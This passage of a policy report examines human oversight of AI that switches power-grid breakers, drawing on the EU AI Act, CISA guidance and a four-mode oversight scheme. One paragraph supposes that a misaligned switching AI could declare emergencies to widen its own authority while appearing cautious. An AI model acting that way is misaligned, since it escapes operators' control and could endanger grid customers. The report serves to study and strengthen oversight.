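The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify an AI system only by its intended purpose, so keeping an operator in the loop does not take it out of the high-risk class. This seems right, given how readily people accept a machine's advice. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because an AI system has to meet several conditions at once to fall within it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative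 interpretation.

An AI system on the Annex III list can be exempt from the high-risk class under certain conditions if it poses no significant risk of harm. The vendor makes this assessment itself but must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The vendor must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

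Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the Act does not ban fully automated operation. They explain that oversight should, where relevant, include built-in limits that the AI cannot override. Supervisors also need suitable competence, training and authority.

An operator who receives switching recommendations can meet these requirements fairly easily by rejecting bad ones. If the AI operates the breakers itself, Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Halting safely is harder on a grid than on a single machine. If the AI opens one line and plans to close another ten seconds later, stopping it in between may leave a district depending on a single line. The vendor therefore has to decide in advance whether the stop button completes the second action or undoes the first.

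Article 14 does not specify how quickly a supervisor must be able to notice a problem and act. The thirty-minute rule in force for North American grid operators in 2003 was more specific. A similar rule for AI could require the company to show that an operator can detect and reverse a bad switching action before the next line reaches its limit.

### Why the duties start in December 2027

The duties for infrastructure AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the start to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026.

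The European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on late technical standards and guidance and on member states that had not yet set up the necessary authorities. They also expected that keeping the original date would significantly raise companies' costs. These are reasonable grounds for some delay, because a vendor will struggle to prove that oversight is effective when there is no agreed way to measure it.

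A less visible exemption for existing systems may matter more than the new date. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that. The date the first unit went on the market applies to every later unit of the same type and model. A vendor that sells its switching AI to one grid company in November 2027 could therefore sell the same design to 19 neighbouring companies over the next five years without meeting the high-risk requirements for any of them.

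This gives the vendor a reason to leave the design alone, even if a change would make it safer. Vendors often retrain and update AI systems, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as a significant change. Vendors and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change. A privately owned grid company would not normally be a public authority.

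A company that uses AI must already take measures to help its staff understand it. The Omnibus relaxed this duty too, and the company need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. For factory machinery, the Omnibus moved most of the AI requirements into separate machinery legislation. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements there, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

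In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) want governments and companies to act before AI is so deeply embedded in infrastructure that problems become too expensive to fix. They compare AI with the internet connections that utilities began to install in the 1990s, which have left utilities struggling with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene or reverse course.

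The argument mainly concerns the United States, but it also applies to the EU's postponement. It is stronger for dependence on AI than for software design, because a vendor can add a stop button in 2028, but a company that let its experienced switching staff go in 2026 may need years to replace them.

### What the security agencies advise

CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* deals more directly with equipment. CISA wrote this guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies, and they published it in December 2025. They give operators four principles:

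- understand AI and its risks
- consider whether AI is the right tool for the job
- set up governance and testing
- build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

A grid company following this advice would first ask whether ordinary automation could do the switching. If the company still wanted the AI, it would test the AI away from the live grid, then send it grid data without giving it a permanent connection back into the control network. This setup suits an AI that recommends actions, because the operator can read the recommendations on a separate screen and operate the breakers through the existing controls.

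The agencies are more cautious about AI that operates breakers. They advise operators to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where an AI changes the control logic, they want safety thresholds or separate sensor readings to bring in a person. They also say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

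They usefully suggest training staff to check an AI's output against independent sources, such as voltage readings or what staff can see and hear. If the switching AI reports that a line is close to its limit, the operator could check a meter at the substation. The experience of FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 showed that staff also need to practise acting on information that conflicts with their screens.

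The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills. They want operators to be able to return every AI-enabled process to ordinary automation or manual operation, and to set thresholds for doing so. They also say emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. But they do not say how often staff should practise working without the AI, or how long they should be able to do so.

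They also suggest terms for vendor contracts. The operator should control when AI features are on or off, and should ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. The vendor should tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. If 20 companies used the same switching AI and one discovered that it gave improper advice, this last term could lead the vendor to warn the other 19.

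CISA and its partners list tighter coupling of actions as one effect of unreliable AI and say it increases the risk of cascading failure. This supports the worry that AI could make a grid more fragile, but it is the judgement of security experts, who give no measurements.

The agencies also refer operators to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. An engineer can estimate the consequences of a bad switching action by simulating it, but the likelihood of misalignment is much harder to estimate. Technical standards offer limited help because, as the agencies note, current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing.

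The agencies state that all actions under this guidance are voluntary, so a grid company could ignore it without breaking any rule. Regulators, insurers or customers could still require companies to follow parts of it.

### Four ways to divide the work

Sharma and Pursiainen propose that operators choose among four modes of oversight according to how fast, complex and dangerous a task is. The table gives their examples for electricity and general operations.

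| Mode | What people do | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits and fallbacks beforehand | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation, predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action | Restoring service, rearranging the network |
| Human in command | Set goals, limits and rules for escalation | Large outages and other crises |

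Under this scheme, an operator should normally approve the switching AI's actions because they rearrange the network. Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to change modes or use several at once. They would accept more autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time.

The paper's recommendations for particular sectors mostly concern robots. For drones and other machines that inspect power lines, it suggests a human on or in the loop, with people taking strategic command during a large outage. In transport, it suggests that people supervise routine operation and have more direct control in emergencies. The paper is conceptual and does not test whether operators perform better with the recommended mode.

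The scheme is sensible because it does not ask people to make decisions in milliseconds. But the same switching action can fall under different modes. Opening a breaker in quiet conditions requires approval because it counts as rearranging the network, but during a cascade it counts as emergency protection and requires no approval.

Someone or something therefore has to decide when an emergency has begun. If the switching AI decides, it can give itself more authority by declaring one. A misaligned AI might do this often, and each declaration could look cautious. It would be safer for a separate device to grant that authority when its own measurements cross a fixed limit, and to return control to the operator after a set time.

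### What the rules leave out

The next table compares the Act's oversight duties, the agencies' guidance and the four modes on five things a supervisor of the switching AI would need.

| Protection | EU AI Act | CISA and partners | Sharma and Pursiainen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time to intervene | Partly: a way to stop the AI, but no minimum time | Partly: a warning about fast problems, but no minimum time | Partly: approval before important actions, and timely transfer of control |
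| Independent information | Partly: output that people can interpret, but no separate readings | Yes: alternative sensors | Partly: systems that people can monitor, but no separate readings |
| Practised manual operation | Partly: trained supervisors, but no manual drills | Partly: manual skills and a fallback, but no schedule for practice | Partly: simulations and exercises |
| Limits on AI authority | Yes, where appropriate | Yes | Yes |
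| Different suppliers | No | No, but vendors should disclose their supply chain | No |
| Binding | Yes, from December 2027 | No | No |

Limits on an AI's authority receive the most attention, probably because they are easy to write down and inspect. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether an AI that controls switching has permission to open a particular breaker. But the inspector would have to stage a bad decision and watch the operator respond to find out whether the operator could catch one in time.

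The company could run that test, though, by timing how long operators take to reject harmful advice in a drill. If operators took 12 minutes on average and the grid could tolerate the mistake for 20, the company would have some evidence that oversight works. It should also look at the slowest responses, because an operator could take 30 minutes even when the average is 12.

The lack of any rule on suppliers is harder to fix through duties on individual companies, because twenty grid companies could each truthfully report that they had complied while all relying on the same model. A regulator that knew which AI model each company used could see this shared weakness and limit how much of a region relied on one model, but that limit would not help much if the alternatives made similar mistakes.

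### The case against strict oversight duties

A rule that requires human approval can cause the failure it is meant to prevent if approval takes too long. Suppose a power line can safely carry an overload for 15 minutes, and relieving the overload takes four switching actions. If an operator needs five minutes to check each action, the last approval comes after 20 minutes, when the line has already tripped.

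This is a good objection to a rule that requires separate approval for every action, but a weaker objection to oversight in general. The operator could check the four actions as a single plan, which might take eight minutes. Engineers could also approve standard responses in advance, such as which breaker to open if a certain line overloads. Neither approach helps in the last seconds of a cascade, but the AI Act and the four modes both allow for automation then.

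Oversight is also expensive. Keeping one extra person at a desk around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time employees, or £336,000 a year if each costs £80,000. A large grid company whose AI saves £5 million a year can easily afford this, but for a small water company whose AI saves £200,000, the cost would exceed the savings. Strict oversight duties could therefore leave smaller operators with older and less reliable tools.

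Regulators can reduce this problem by basing the amount of human oversight they require on what the AI is allowed to control. The small company could use an AI that predicts when pumps need repair but can't send commands, and its existing staff could review the predictions during the day. If the company wants an AI to run the pumps overnight, it should count supervision as part of the AI's cost.

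Companies may also appoint a supervisor mainly to have someone to blame. Suppose an operator receives 120 switching recommendations in an eight-hour shift and needs ten minutes to check one properly. The operator can check 48 and has to approve or reject the other 72 without doing so. If one of those decisions causes a blackout, the company can point to the operator's signature. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomous systems already make it unclear how responsibility is divided among designers, operators and owners, and a signature can make that division look clearer than it is.

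The best reply to this objection is to hold the company responsible for the conditions of the job. The AI Act partly does this by requiring supervisors to have competence, training and authority. CISA and its partners recommend that logs distinguish the AI's actions from those of people. If logs also recorded how long each approval took, an investigator could see that the operator had four minutes for a ten-minute task and ask the managers why they had arranged the work that way. Without such records, the objection is largely correct, and a formal approval step may be worse than openly automatic control because it hides that nobody is checking.

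The most difficult objection to strict oversight duties is that they delay AI that would prevent accidents. Suppose the switching AI would prevent ten small outages a year, each of which would leave 10,000 customers without power for two hours. That is 200,000 customer-hours without power a year. If a company waits three years for better oversight before using the AI, its customers will have 600,000 customer-hours of outages that the AI would have prevented, and some of the affected customers may depend on medical equipment at home.

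But suppose the AI also has a hidden flaw that could black out ten million customers for ten hours, or 100 million customer-hours. The AI would then reduce outages overall only if such a blackout happened less than once in 500 years. Three years of good performance is too short a record to tell whether it would happen once in 50 years or once in 5,000. Whether people think strict oversight is worth the delay will therefore depend on how often they expect the flaw to cause a blackout.

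A company can get some of the benefit while it waits. The switching AI can start by making recommendations, and operators can act on those they have time to check. This would prevent fewer outages than full automation, but it would show how often the operators disagreed with the AI and who was right. The company should keep testing the operators with deliberately bad recommendations, because a year without disagreement could mean either that the AI is excellent or that the operators have stopped checking.
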